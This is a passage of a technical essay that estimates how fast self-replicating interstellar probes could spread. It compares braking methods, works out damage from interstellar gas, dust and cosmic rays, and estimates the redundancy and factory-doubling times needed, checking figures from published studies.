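Stopping the 30-gram replicator from 0.99c would take about 1.5 kg of antimatter. In March 2026, physicists at CERN drove 92 antiprotons about eight kilometres by truck and stored them for over a month in total, according to the BASE collaboration's *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026). The probe would need about 10²⁵ times as many antiprotons. Storage time is less of a problem, because the trip to Proxima Centauri at 0.99c would take only about seven months on board.

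Charged antiprotons repel one another, so a probe would have to store neutral antimatter. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) proposes liquid or solid antihydrogen, which a magnetic field could hold away from the container walls. Forecasts of production differ widely. Keane and Zhang cite the physicist Frank Close, who estimated that making a microgram with present methods would take a thousand years. They also cite Robert Frisbee, who expected output to grow about ten-thousandfold per decade, as antiproton beams have.

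Much of the fuel also produces no thrust. Keane and Zhang calculate an exhaust speed of 0.69c for the charged pions, but electrically neutral particles carry off a large part of the energy in all directions. If the pions carried 60%, the effective exhaust speed would be about 0.41c, and the probe's mass would rise from 3.2 kg to about 18 kg. An older estimate by Frisbee assumed an exhaust speed of about 0.3c. It found that a rocket carrying 100 tonnes would burn 40 million tons of antimatter to accelerate to 0.42c and stop again. Under those assumptions, braking alone would take a mass ratio of several hundred, compared with 2.2 at Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speed. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) adds that nearly all the products of annihilation are hazardous to electronics if they leak from the engine. A probe of a few kilograms has little mass to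 spare for shielding.

### A way round the exponential

The forum post *Decelerating* points out that a ship could release the replicator on a sail and use the rest of the ship as a laser that pushes the sail backwards. The ship itself would fly on past the star, so it would not have to spend most of its fuel on slowing down.

The fuel needed then grows in proportion to the energy instead of exponentially. With perfect conversion, and leaving out the mass of the sail, stopping 30 grams would take about 3 kg of fusion fuel from 0.5c and about 52 kg from 0.99c. A fusion rocket would need 1.3 billion tonnes to stop the same mass from 0.99c. But if the replicator could survive the acceleration of a Starshot launch, the ship's laser would have to emit about 840 gigawatts for 20 minutes, four times the power of Starshot's ground array, and keep the beam on a sail up to 95 million km away. Slower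 braking would need less power, but the beam would have to reach even farther. The laws of physics allow such a laser, but it is less plausible than the rocket it would replace.

### Magnetic sails

A magnetic sail slows a craft without fuel. The sail is a superconducting loop carrying a large current, and its magnetic field turns back protons in the interstellar gas. Each proton takes away some of the craft's momentum. The loop must be huge because the gas is so thin.

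Gros (2017), in *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails*, simulated individual protons flying into such a loop. He found that the loop turns back protons over an effective area of

A = 0.081πR² [ln(I / (1.55 million amperes × v/c))]³,

where R is the loop's radius and I is its current. The area falls to zero when the current drops to 1.55 million amperes times v/c, because the field is then too weak to turn the protons round. A current 2.7 times higher gives the shortest braking distance for a given mass. The craft then stops after

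x = 3.1 m / (ρπR²),

where m is its mass and ρ is the density of ionized gas. In other words, the loop must sweep through a column of gas with about three times the mass of the craft.

Gros calculates that a craft travelling to Proxima Centauri at 0.1c would need a loop 1,600 km in radius and have a total mass of 1,500 tonnes. It would brake over the last 0.37 light years, and the whole trip would take 58 years. Allowing 100 years for the trip reduces the mass to 400 tonnes. At a thirtieth of 0.1c, a 1.5-tonne craft with a 47-km loop could stop even in gas 20 times thinner, but it would take 12,000 years to reach a star 39.5 light years away.

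The next table applies his formulas to a craft that brakes within one light year, in gas with 0.1 protons per cubic centimetre. This slows the craft to 100 km per second, after which starlight or the stellar wind could slow it the rest of the way. The last row is a rough extrapolation because his equations leave out relativity.

| Probe speed | Current | Loop radius | Total mass | Braking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
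| 0.01c | 42,000 A | 60 km | 6 t | 250 years |
| 0.1c | 420,000 A | 600 km | 570 t | 52 years |
| 0.5c | 2.1 million A | 3,000 km | 14,000 t | about 20 years |

Halving the braking distance doubles the loop's radius and the mass. If the gas is 20 times thinner, as it is in the emptier regions near the Sun, both are 20 times larger.

A lighter craft needs a longer distance to stop with a magnetic sail. A craft with a total mass of 30 grams, travelling at 0.01c, would need about 190,000 light years, more than the width of the Milky Way's disc. Superconducting wire ten times lighter for the same current would cut that a hundredfold, to 1,900 light years. For their light replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg therefore gave up very little by leaving out magnetic sails.

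Leaving out magnetic sails makes a large difference for the 500-tonne replicator. By the same formulas, a replicator with a sail could stop from 0.1c with a total mass of about 1,000 tonnes, less than it would need with the ideal fusion rocket. At 0.5c, the total would be 14,000 tonnes instead of 340,000. Magnetic sails therefore help most with heavy probes, which are the hardest to launch.

Other studies are more optimistic. In *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration*, Perakis and Hein (2016) consider an 8.25-tonne craft slowing down from 0.05c. A magnetic sail alone would take about 40 years, and an electric sail, which repels protons with positively charged wires, would take 35. Using the magnetic sail first and then the electric sail would take 29, because magnetic sails work better at high speed and electric sails at low speed. The 40-year figure assumes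 a magnetic sail with a radius of 1,000 km, which Perakis and Hein call unrealistic. At the mass they allow, its wire could carry at most about 4,000 amperes. Gros's threshold at 0.05c is about 78,000 amperes, so in his model the sail would hardly slow the craft.

The disagreement is about whether the gas acts as separate particles or as a fluid that piles up in front of the loop. Gros treats it as separate particles but finds the conditions for a pile-up borderline, and says that more detailed simulations are needed to settle the question. No experiment can settle it yet. According to *Chasing Nomadic Worlds* (2023), two small satellites have carried prototype electric sails, but no prototype magnetic sail appears to exist. A loop hundreds of kilometres across would also be exposed to dust for decades.

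### Braking by starlight

A very light sail can stop by facing its destination star, so that the starlight pushes against it. In *Deceleration of high-velocity interstellar photon sails into bound orbits at α Centauri*, Heller and Hippke (2017) simulated a sail 316 metres square with a total mass of 86 grams. It would pass Alpha Centauri A at five times the star's radius, where the light would push against it at up to about 1,600 g. It would then turn edge-on so that the light would not speed it up again. The star's gravity would help bend its path towards Alpha Centauri B, where it would brake again before going on to Proxima.

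The top arrival speed was 13,800 km per second, or 0.046c. *Optimized trajectories to the nearest stars using lightweight high-velocity photon sails*, a follow-up by Heller, Hippke and Kervella (2017), found that a sail could arrive at 17,050 km per second (0.057c) if it passed the other side of the star. The flight to Alpha Centauri would then take about 75 years, plus 46 more to Proxima. Sirius A is much brighter, so a sail could arrive there at 0.125c and still stop. The flight would take 69 years, even though Sirius A is twice as far away.

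The highest speed from which a star can stop a sail grows with the square root of L/(rσ), where L is the star's luminosity, r is the sail's closest distance to the star and σ is the sail's mass per unit area. Proxima, a red dwarf like most stars, could stop the same sail from at most about 1,280 km per second, less than 0.005c. Stopping from 0.5c at Alpha Centauri A would take a sail more than a hundred times lighter per unit area, but most of this sail's mass is already a single layer of carbon atoms, which is about as thin as matter gets.

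Even the published speeds may be too high. The follow-up design allows only 9 grams for both the stiffening frame and the coating of a 100,000-square-metre sail. That is about an eighth of the mass of the carbon layer, yet the coating has to reflect 99.99% of the light. Starshot's sail and payload together have about 300 times as much mass per unit area as this design, so Alpha Centauri A could slow them by well under 1,000 km per second. Forgan, Heller and Hippke (2017) add in *Photogravimagnetic assists of light sails* that the star's magnetic field would also act on a sail with any electric charge, which complicates steering.

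### Lasers at home and at the destination

Robert Forward proposed braking a probe with the same laser that launched it. The sail's outer ring would detach, fly ahead and reflect the laser light back onto the inner part, slowing it. *Proxima Centauri* (2017), on the interstellar-flight website Centauri Dreams, gives the laser's power as 75,000 terawatts for a mission to Epsilon Eridani. That is only a five-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI with even a small part of a Dyson swarm could power the laser.

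The difficulty is keeping the beam narrow all the way to the other star, which according to *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* takes optics thousands of kilometres wide. The ring must also keep an accurate mirror shape while the light pushes it away, and *The Andromeda Study* (2017) reports that Andrews and Zubrin objected that the required accuracy is implausible. An AI might build the optics for the nearest stars, but for a target 100 light years away they would have to be more than 20 times wider than for Proxima Centauri to focus the beam to an equally small spot.

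Once a probe has arrived by any method, its successors can build a laser there. Centauri Dreams' *laser technologies for starflight* (2013) describes Young Bae's "photonic railway", which has lasers at both ends of a route. Robots would assemble the far lasers from parts shipped from Earth, but self-replicating probes could make the parts on site. Later craft would then need only a sail, without the engines and braking fuel that the first probes carried.

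Stopping these later craft is easier than launching them, because light that bounces off an approaching sail gains energy from the sail's motion. Braking a perfectly reflective sail from 0.5c takes only 58% as much light as launching it to that speed, and braking from 0.99c takes only 7%.

The followers could leave long before the laser was ready. A pioneer at 0.1c reaches Proxima Centauri after 42 years, and a follower at 0.5c could leave more than 33 years later without arriving first. Launching followers this early is risky because the sender would get no news from the pioneer until 46 years after the pioneer's launch. If the pioneer had failed, every follower already on its way would fly straight past the star.

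Lasers at the destination speed up reinforcements but not the expansion front, because by definition nobody has built a laser beyond the front. The front's speed depends on what the pioneers can do without such lasers.

| Braking method | 0.01c | 0.1c | 0.5c | 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | Yes | Yes, with much fuel | Only with near-ideal fuel use and a heavy craft | No |
| Fusion rocket | Yes | Yes | Only with better exhaust than current designs | No |
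| Antimatter rocket | Yes, but unnecessary | Yes, but unnecessary | If kilograms or less can be stored | If kilograms can be stored |
| Magnetic sail | Craft of several tonnes | Craft of hundreds of tonnes | Perhaps, for craft of 10,000 tonnes | No worked design |
| Starlight | Sunlike or brighter stars, with an ideal sail | Very bright stars, with an ideal sail | No | No |
| Laser at home | Nearby stars | Nearby stars | Nearby stars, in principle | Nearby stars, in principle |
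| Laser at the destination | Followers only | Followers only | Followers only | Followers only |

Of the four speeds, 0.1c is the fastest that pioneers could use without near-perfect engines or stored antimatter, though they would still need a working fusion rocket or a very large magnetic sail. A speed of 0.5c is physically possible, and an AI far better at engineering than people might reach it. The case for 0.99c depends almost entirely on antimatter, in amounts about 10²⁵ times larger than anyone has transported.

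## Damage on the way from gas, dust and radiation

The gas that slows a magnetic sail also hits the probe throughout its flight. This gas and the dust mixed with it make up the interstellar medium. About nine-tenths of the medium's atoms are hydrogen, and most of the rest are helium.

### What lies between the stars

The Sun is in, or just beside, a gas cloud less than about ten light years across. Crawford (2010), in *Project Icarus*, puts the cloud's density at 0.1 to 0.2 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre. *Ionization Sources of the Local Interstellar Clouds* (2025) gives 0.22 for neutral hydrogen alone as it enters the solar system, so the total is slightly higher. The cloud and its neighbours are inside the Local Bubble, an emptier region with 0.005 to 0.04 atoms per cubic centimetre. *Toward a 2D H I Map of the Local Interstellar Medium* (2025) places the bubble's edge, where denser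 clouds begin, about 330 light years away.

Clouds fill only 6 to 19% of the space within 50 light years, so a long route near the Sun runs mostly through the thinner gas outside them. The calculations below use 0.2 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre for the whole route, which probably overstates the damage from gas several times over. Crawford recommends such caution when designing a probe. A defender estimating how well an attacker's probes might do should instead assume the thinner gas.

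Dust makes up roughly 1% of the interstellar medium's mass. The Ulysses spacecraft spent 16 years recording grains that drifted into the solar system. Krüger and Strub (2015) use its data in *16 Years of Ulysses Interstellar Dust Measurements in the Solar System* to calculate a dust density of 2.1 × 10⁻²⁴ kg per cubic metre and a gas-to-dust mass ratio of 193. An earlier analysis, *Aspects of the Mass Distribution of Interstellar Dust Grains*, found three times as much dust. *Dust in the Local Interstellar Wind* gives a gas-to-dust ratio of 94, or half that if it includes estimates for the smallest and largest grains.

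Most grains are much smaller than a micrometre. In one common model, the number of grains with radius a is proportional to a⁻³·⁵, so grains ten times larger are more than 3,000 times rarer. Grains recorded by spacecraft detectors had an average radius of about 0.3 micrometres, but some reached 2 micrometres and perhaps 4.5. Radar surveys have reported interstellar meteoroids of 10 to 30 micrometres. Another standard model, however, contains almost no grains larger than one micrometre. Estimates of abundance are therefore least certain for the largest grains, which are the most dangerous to a probe.

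### Gas as a beam, dust as an explosion

Atoms in interstellar gas move slowly compared with a fast probe, so in the probe's frame they all arrive from straight ahead at nearly the same speed. Lubin and colleagues calculate that at 0.2c the hydrogen nuclei form a beam of 19-million-electronvolt protons that spreads by only about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

A dust grain hits as a dense cluster of such particles, because the few electronvolts holding each atom in place are tiny compared with the energy of the impact. Even at 0.01c, a carbon atom hits with more than half a million electronvolts. The grain breaks up on impact and heats a narrow channel in the surface so quickly that the material explodes outwards and leaves a crater. A silicate grain one micrometre in radius delivers about 4.5 joules at 0.1c. At 0.99c it delivers 5,500 joules, more than a typical rifle bullet.

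The next table gives the energy that reaches each square centimetre of the probe's front per light year. It assumes 0.2 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre, helium that adds 40% to the gas's mass, and dust equal to 1% of that mass.

| Probe speed | Energy of each proton | Energy from gas | Energy from dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 47 thousand eV | 2 kJ | 20 J |
| 0.1c | 4.7 million eV | 200 kJ | 2 kJ |
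| 0.5c | 145 million eV | 6.2 MJ | 62 kJ |
| 0.99c | 5.7 billion eV | 240 MJ | 2.4 MJ |

The gas barely slows the probe, which would meet only 44 micrograms of it per square centimetre over 100 light years.

Heating is a bigger concern at the highest speed. At 0.5c, the gas heats the front slightly less than sunlight heats a surface near Earth. At 0.99c, it delivers about 540 kilowatts per square metre, 400 times as much as sunlight. If the front surface absorbed all of this heat and radiated it all from the same side, it would reach about 1,750 kelvin.

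Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, simulated spherical craft at up to 0.99c in gas five times denser. He concludes that they would keep their speed, but his figures do not support his other conclusion, that no passive material could survive the heat. He reports 36.4 megawatts on a sphere 10 metres in radius at 0.99c, but his formula gives that power at 0.9c and about 460 megawatts at 0.99c. Even 460 megawatts would heat the front to an average of only about 2,250 kelvin, and graphite stays solid to well above 3,000 kelvin.

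### Tracks and craters on the way to Alpha Centauri

The most detailed study of surface damage is *The Interaction of Relativistic Spacecrafts with the Interstellar Medium*, by Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016). They considered gram-scale craft made of quartz or graphite, at speeds from 0.05c to 0.5c. For each of the 16 most common elements in the gas, they calculated how much energy a nucleus loses per nanometre of material. They compared this with laboratory measurements of the energy loss at which fast ions leave permanent tracks.

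Only heavy nuclei such as oxygen and iron leave tracks. On the way to Alpha Centauri, they could damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 mm and graphite to about 0.01 mm. At 0.2c and above, they leave no tracks in graphite, because a faster nucleus loses less energy per nanometre.

Dust damages the surface much more than gas does, although it delivers only a hundredth of the energy. Hoang and colleagues assume that half of a grain's kinetic energy goes into evaporating material. On that assumption, a craft travelling to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c loses about 0.5 mm of its surface to dust if the amount of gas along the route is the lowest astronomers have measured, and about three times as much if it is the highest. Melting goes deeper, to about 3 mm in quartz and 1 mm in graphite. Hoang and colleagues recommend a shield of 1 to 3 mm of graphite, while Bailer-Jones suggests about 1 cm of graphite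 or quartz.

Erosion grows with the distance and with the dust's kinetic energy. Extended to 100 light years, their result implies a loss of about 0.08 mm at 0.01c, 8 mm at 0.1c and 24 cm at 0.5c. For a probe with a front of one square centimetre, that is about 0.02, 2 and 54 grams of graphite. Crawford uses an older method from the Daedalus study and finds that a flight of six light years at 0.1c would erode about 5 kg of beryllium per square metre. Scaled to 100 light years, the same probe would lose 8 grams of beryllium at 0.1c and about 250 at 0.5c. A 30-gram replicator could carry either shield at 0.1c, but at 0.5c either one would outweigh it.

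Nobody has tested these numbers directly, because no laboratory can accelerate a dust grain to such speeds. Bailer-Jones wrote in November 2026 that there had been no impact experiments even at 0.05c to 0.1c. Recent mission studies still rely on the 2016 estimate. One of them, *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026), proposes using the probes as dust detectors. At 0.2c, dust would strike the 0.08-square-metre rim of a disc flying edge-on every 3.2 seconds, with an energy of about 0.04 joules per impact, so the mission could map the dust along its route.

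### Radiation inside the probe

Gas atoms that penetrate the surface can still damage electronics. Lubin and colleagues calculated this for a thin silicon disc flying edge-on at 0.2c. Protons in the gas stop within about 2.2 mm of silicon, so a thick rim shields the circuits behind it from protons arriving head-on. But the atoms also move slightly sideways, and those that hit the faces of the disc would give the circuits about 1.2 million rads a year. (A rad is a hundredth of a joule absorbed per kilogram.) Ordinary chips fail at about 10,000 rads and radiation-hardened ones can take more than a million, while some devices built for particle accelerators survive over 10 million a year.

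On a disc 10 cm across, a silicon rim raised by 0.1 mm would block most of the atoms moving sideways and weigh only about 0.2 grams. The rim works only if the disc stays edge-on, but the disc's front edge would pick up an electric charge, and the interstellar magnetic field would then rock the disc back and forth about every half hour. Spinning the disc or fitting it with tiny thrusters could prevent this.

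When particles stop in the craft's material, they also produce X-rays, which penetrate much further. Lubin and colleagues find that electrons hitting the front at 0.2c turn only about a ten-thousandth of their energy into X-rays. The most energetic X-rays have about 10,000 electronvolts, and about 50 micrometres of lead or titanium would absorb nine-tenths of them. They conclude that X-rays are not a serious problem for a craft flying edge-on.

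Protons from the gas penetrate deeper at higher speeds. A 0.1c proton stops in about 0.2 mm of silicon, but a 0.5c proton stops only after about 15 cm of water or 17 grams of graphite per square centimetre. At 0.5c, a shield against gas would therefore increase the mass of a 30-gram replicator by more than half. The probe would still need the shield while braking, so with Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, its mass before braking would rise from 20 kg to about 32 kg.

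At 0.99c, protons would pass through the replicator, each losing about 2 million electronvolts for every gram per square centimetre of material it crossed. The dose from hydrogen alone would be 6 billion rads per light year. This is about 60 million joules per kilogram, nearly the energy needed to separate diamond into individual atoms. The craft could radiate this heat away, but over each light year, which would take less than two months by the craft's own clock, a computer on board would have to survive 600 times the dose that accelerator electronics tolerate in a year.

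According to Oleg Semyonov's *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight*, a solid shield would need tens of centimetres of iron or several metres of water to stop such particles. Semyonov prefers a thin disc that strips electrons from incoming atoms, followed by a strong magnet that deflects the bare nuclei. The disc is necessary because a magnetic field does not deflect neutral atoms. At speeds below 0.8c, a 10-tesla magnet would have to be about two metres thick. At 0.99c, a proton in the same field would turn in a circle more than two metres in radius, so the magnet would have to be larger.

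Neither solution suits a 30-gram replicator. A water shield three metres thick weighs 300 grams for each square centimetre it covers. Keeping one square centimetre of this shield until arrival would increase the antimatter probe's mass from 3.2 kg to about 35 kg. Putting the fuel in front instead would expose frozen antihydrogen to a beam that heats it at 54 watts per square centimetre.

Braking makes shielding harder because a rocket must then point its exhaust forwards, where the shield was. Semyonov calculated that even a 100-terawatt engine's exhaust could not clear the gas out of the way above 0.2c. He suggests mounting swivelling engines around the sides so that they can fire forwards past the shield.

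### How many probes to send

A shield of ordinary thickness cannot stop the rare large grains. Armstrong and Sandberg leave out shields and send spare probes instead. They assume a probe can repair minor damage and survive an impact of up to 800 kJ, about the energy of a grenade. A grain of 1.46 × 10⁻¹² kg, about 5 micrometres in radius, carries that much energy at 0.99c.

A probe with frontal area A that travels a distance d sweeps out a volume dA. If space contains ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, the probe will hit dAρ of them on average. Because the hits are random, its chance of meeting none is exp(−dAρ). For an average of one probe to arrive, the sender must launch

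R = exp(dAρ).

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a frontal area of 1 cm² and estimate 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre between galaxies. Their text gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, but their table gives 4.09 billion parsecs, a thousand times farther. Only the larger distance fits their published R, the number of probes needed for one to arrive on average, of 30.7. It gives 3.5 expected hits per probe and an R of about 34, while the smaller distance gives an R of 1.004. They round up to 40 probes per galaxy "in order to guarantee that one arrives", but with an R of 30.7, sending 40 still leaves a 27% chance that none arrives. Reducing this to 5% would take about 92 probes.

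Dust is much denser inside the Milky Way. Hoang and colleagues quote a rule, based on several sets of measurements in the solar system, that about 0.09 × (m / 10⁻¹⁵ kg)⁻¹·¹ interstellar grains heavier than m cross each square centimetre per year. If the grains drift past at 26 km per second, the local medium contains about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ grains per cubic centimetre that could destroy a probe at 0.99c, over a billion times the intergalactic figure. Distributing Krüger and Strub's dust density across grain sizes with the a⁻³·⁵ model, with no grains larger than 10 micrometres, gives about half as many destructive grains.

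Hoang and colleagues put the chance of a fatal hit on the way to Alpha Centauri at 10⁻⁵⁰ with the standard grain model. With the flux rule, they put the chance of hitting a grain above 10 micrometres at 8 in 100 million. The second figure appears far too low, because a craft at 0.2c sweeps up over 2,000 times as many grains as a detector that the grains drift past. Allowing for this, the chance is about 1% for their gram-scale craft.

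The next table applies the redundancy formula to a 100-light-year flight, using Armstrong and Sandberg's 800-kJ threshold and 1 cm² frontal area. The last three columns show R if the number of large grains is a tenth of the flux rule's prediction, equal to it, or ten times as large.

| Probe speed | Radius of smallest fatal grain | Expected fatal hits | R, a tenth of the grains | R, flux rule | R, ten times the grains |
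|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 260 µm | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1c | 55 µm | 0.014 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5c | 18 µm | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 420 |
| 0.99c | 5 µm | 34 | 31 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴⁹ |

At 0.1c and below, large grains hardly matter. At 0.5c, the sender needs between one or two and several hundred probes per target. At 0.99c, the uncertainty about large grains is too wide to tell whether an unshielded flight of this length is possible. A flight to Proxima Centauri would need only about four probes by the flux rule, so a fast expansion could still proceed in short hops.

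Both the lower and the higher grain counts are worth considering. If dust is concentrated in the local clouds and these fill an eighth of the route, the number of hits falls to an eighth. A model of dust in the outer solar system, which Hoang and colleagues also use, predicts about a tenth as many large grains on the way to Alpha Centauri as the flux rule does.

The grenade threshold of 800 kJ is high for a 30-gram object. By Hoang and colleagues' method, that much energy would evaporate more than a third of it. Either lowering the threshold to 100 kJ or increasing the frontal area to 10 cm² would make fatal collisions about ten times as common. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the whole probe could fit within a frontal area of 1 cm² while coasting. This is conceivable for the light fusion probe at 0.1c, which would be a rod about three metres long. But the fission probe's 35 tonnes of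 uranium would form a rod 18 km long, and the antimatter probe's fuel would stretch more than half a kilometre.

They acknowledge that dust inside the galaxy may make it impossible to launch directly from the Sun to other galaxies, and suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. A probe travelling at 0.1c would take about 100,000 years to cover 3,000 parsecs. That is short compared with a flight between galaxies, but much longer than any expansion within 100 light years of the Sun would take.

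### Ten thousand years of cosmic rays

Slow probes suffer less from gas and dust but spend longer exposed to cosmic rays. These are mostly protons that already move at close to the speed of light, and they arrive from every direction, so a shield at the front does little. Semyonov estimates that nearly complete protection would take five metres of water on every side.

Lubin and colleagues calculate a radiation dose of about 200 rads over 30 years. They give the yearly dose as 0.6 rads, but their calculation works out to about 6. At that rate, a probe travelling 100 light years would receive about 1,300 rads at 0.5c, 6,300 at 0.1c and 63,000 at 0.01c. The slowest probe would exceed the limit for ordinary chips but not for hardened ones.

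Single errors also accumulate. According to figures that Semyonov cites, cosmic rays near Earth can cause ten memory errors a day in a commercial component but only one every 2,800 years in a hardened one. At those rates, the commercial component would accumulate more than 36 million errors over 10,000 years, and the hardened one about four.

Stored data could survive much longer than working electronics. In the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine, each atom stores one bit. Suppose every 100 electronvolts of absorbed radiation scrambled one atom, which is pessimistic because most of the energy goes into electrons and leaves the nuclei in place. A 10,000-year flight would then damage fewer than one bit in a million, which ordinary error correction could repair. Even after 250 million years, the time to reach Andromeda at 0.01c, the damage would be about 2%. These estimates don't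 include copying errors that build up over many generations of probes.

Using the data would be harder than preserving it, because the machinery that reads it and starts building must also work after 10,000 years. A probe could repair itself on the way, but that takes power. Radioactive sources fade, and Bailer-Jones notes that present devices that turn radioactive decay directly into electricity produce less than a milliwatt from many grams. Hoang et al. and Lubin et al. both suggest drawing power from the heat of the oncoming gas. At 0.5c this heat is about 0.1 watts per square centimetre, but at 0.01c it is less than a millionth of a watt over the same area. The slowest probe therefore gets the least power for repairs, although it has the most time to decay. It might have to stay dormant until the light of its destination star could power it.

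### Shields, needles and spares

*Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) cites a 2018 study that found shielding would add comparatively little mass to a probe carrying inscribed data at speeds below about 0.2c. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) estimates that a 1-cm aluminium shield would add about 2 grams to a craft 1 cm across. A 30-gram replicator could carry that much, though a gram-scale camera could not. A thin foil flying some distance ahead could also break up dust grains before they reached the probe.

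A needle-shaped probe would suffer less of every kind of damage from ahead, because the number of hits, the heat and the shield's mass all grow with the frontal area. Hoang and colleagues' one-gram design is 3 mm wide and 5 cm long. A light sail can't have that shape, so the probe would have to fold it away after launch. Lubin and colleagues calculate that at 0.05c, each square ångström of a face-on surface, roughly the area of an atom, would be hit by one proton a year. The thin carbon sails that could brake by starlight would have to stay folded until they arrived.

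Pushing grains aside is more difficult. Hoang and colleagues found that even a highly charged craft could not repel a grain electrically before it hit. A laser could push grains sideways, or boil off one side of them so that the vapour acted as a small rocket. It would work best from a second craft on the same path, because a beam from the threatened craft itself would push a grain mostly straight back. Centauri Dreams' *Collisions in the Interstellar Medium* (2012) also describes a proposal by Alan Bond to send a cloud of dust ahead of the craft as a shield. (A defender could release dust for the opposite purpose.)

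Spare probes are the simplest protection against rare large grains. The same article quotes the astronomer Jean Schneider, who argued that a mission costing several hundred billion euros would need a collision risk "extremely close to zero". An AI launching thousands of cheap probes could accept losing half of them, since sending twice as many would only double the launch energy. But spares help only if the losses are independent. Gas and cosmic rays damage every probe on a route in much the same way, so if the dose at 0.99c destroys one replicator's computer, it will destroy the others too.

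## Time to build the next generation of probes

A probe that survives the flight and stops at its destination still has to make successors. It must find a suitable body and land on it, grow into a factory, collect energy or fuel, build a launcher and fire the new probes. The first step is short. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, allows five years to find a large enough comet with a two-metre telescope, and eight hours to descend to a small moon from orbit. Launching is also quick once there is enough power. Almost all of the replication time goes into growing the factory and its power supply.

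### Counting doublings

A factory that builds more of its own machines grows exponentially. If its mass doubles every T_d years, growing from mass m to mass M takes

T = T_d × log₂(M/m).

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a NASA working group's estimate of how long it would take to make a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that could not copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the plant first doubled itself once a year, it could finish the job in about 14 years.

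A launcher's final mass depends on how many probes it must send and how fast. Suppose a replicator has a year to launch two probes at 0.1c to each of the nearest 10,000 stars. With a fusion rocket for braking, a 30-gram replicator has a launch mass of 99 grams. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, launching all the probes takes 125 square kilometres of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun. They allow 3.9 kg per square metre, so the collectors weigh about 490,000 tonnes. That is 16 billion times the mass of the replicator, or 34 doublings.

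A 500-tonne replicator has a launch mass of about 1,600 tonnes. Launching the same number of probes requires collectors with four times the area of Earth's surface and a mass of 8 trillion tonnes. Building them takes 34 doublings, the same as for the light replicator, because the energy for each probe rises in proportion to the replicator's mass. The light replicator has far less to build but starts with far less machinery, so it reproduces faster only if small machines double faster than large ones.

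The next table repeats the calculation for all four speeds. It uses fusion braking for speeds up to 0.5c, and antimatter braking with forty probes per star for 0.99c. The three doubling times cover the range of the estimates that follow.

| Probe speed | Doublings | Doubling every 2 weeks | Every year | Every 52 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 26 | 1 year | 26 years | 1,400 years |
| 0.1c | 34 | 1.3 years | 34 years | 1,800 years |
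| 0.5c | 47 | 1.8 years | 47 years | 2,400 years |
| 0.99c | 55 | 2.1 years | 55 years | 2,900 years |

These figures include only the collectors. If the launcher and factories weighed ten times as much as the collectors, they would add three or four doublings. Building in the asteroid belt, where sunlight is about seven times weaker, would add three. Launching 20 probes instead of 20,000 would save ten. The doubling time affects the total build time much more than any of these.

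### Why Freitas's probe needs a thousand years

Freitas's estimate is the slowest and the most detailed. In his design, a 443-tonne seed lands on a small moon of a giant planet, where robots mine and refine ore, then make and assemble parts. The seed grows into a 346,000-tonne factory over 500 years, doubling every 52 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to build a single probe of 10.7 million tonnes, so the first copy leaves 1,000 years after the landing. Armstrong and Sandberg quote 500 years, which covers only half of this process.

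They attribute the delay mainly to slow fuel collection, but ore limits the factory's growth in the first 500 years. Freitas based the factory's composition on the materials that American industry used in the 1970s, including many rare elements. As a result, one kilogram of factory takes about 27 tonnes of ore, and one kilogram of the probe's structure takes 110 tonnes. Molybdenum alone accounts for two thirds of the ore for the probe. Freitas estimates that a design based on more common elements could cut the mass or the replication time by a factor of ten or more. Fuel is also a burden, since balloons floating in the planet's atmosphere have to extract about 10 million tonnes of helium-3 and deuterium, and half of the factory's mass consists of machines that gather or carry fuel.

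Changing how long the seed grows before it starts on a probe would also help. If it started immediately, the probe would take 390,000 years to build. After 500 years of growth, construction would take another 500 years. After 640 years of growth, it would take about 75 years, so the probe could launch about 720 years after the seed landed. After 1,000 years of growth, the factory could build three probes every two years.

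Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, relies on this option of growing for longer. He wants the first settled systems to send out 1,000 to 10,000 probes each, and later ones fewer or none. He uses a round figure of 1,000 years for the replication time. This is slightly too short for the first systems, because at Freitas's growth rate a factory could finish 1,000 probes about 1,240 years after landing and 10,000 after about 1,410. Even for a factory this slow, building ten times as many probes adds only about 170 years.

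About 99% of the mass of Freitas's probe serves only to accelerate the remaining 1%. A fixed launcher would make that mass unnecessary, but it would need a lot of power. The finished factory runs on 5,000 megawatts, and at that rate, supplying the energy for one launch would take almost 900,000 years if the launcher were 50% efficient. A factory that doubles only every 52 years would probably do better to mine fusion fuel, as Freitas proposes, than to wait for enough solar collectors.

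### Making every part from local rock

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a NASA summer study that designed a 100-tonne seed factory for the Moon. The factory would use only local materials and established processing methods. The team assumed that the seed could make its own mass in new components every year, a doubling time 52 times shorter than in Freitas's interstellar design. The one-year figure was a trial value, so it is weak evidence that a real factory could grow that fast.

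The study's main technical concern is closure, a system's ability to supply itself with all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. Von Neumann's first model of a self-reproducing machine avoided the issue by placing the machine in a "sea" of spare parts. A probe at another star would have only rock, ice and gas, and even a tiny gap in closure would stop it. If one millionth of the finished industry's mass had to come from home, after 34 doublings the imported parts would weigh 16,000 times as much as the original replicator.

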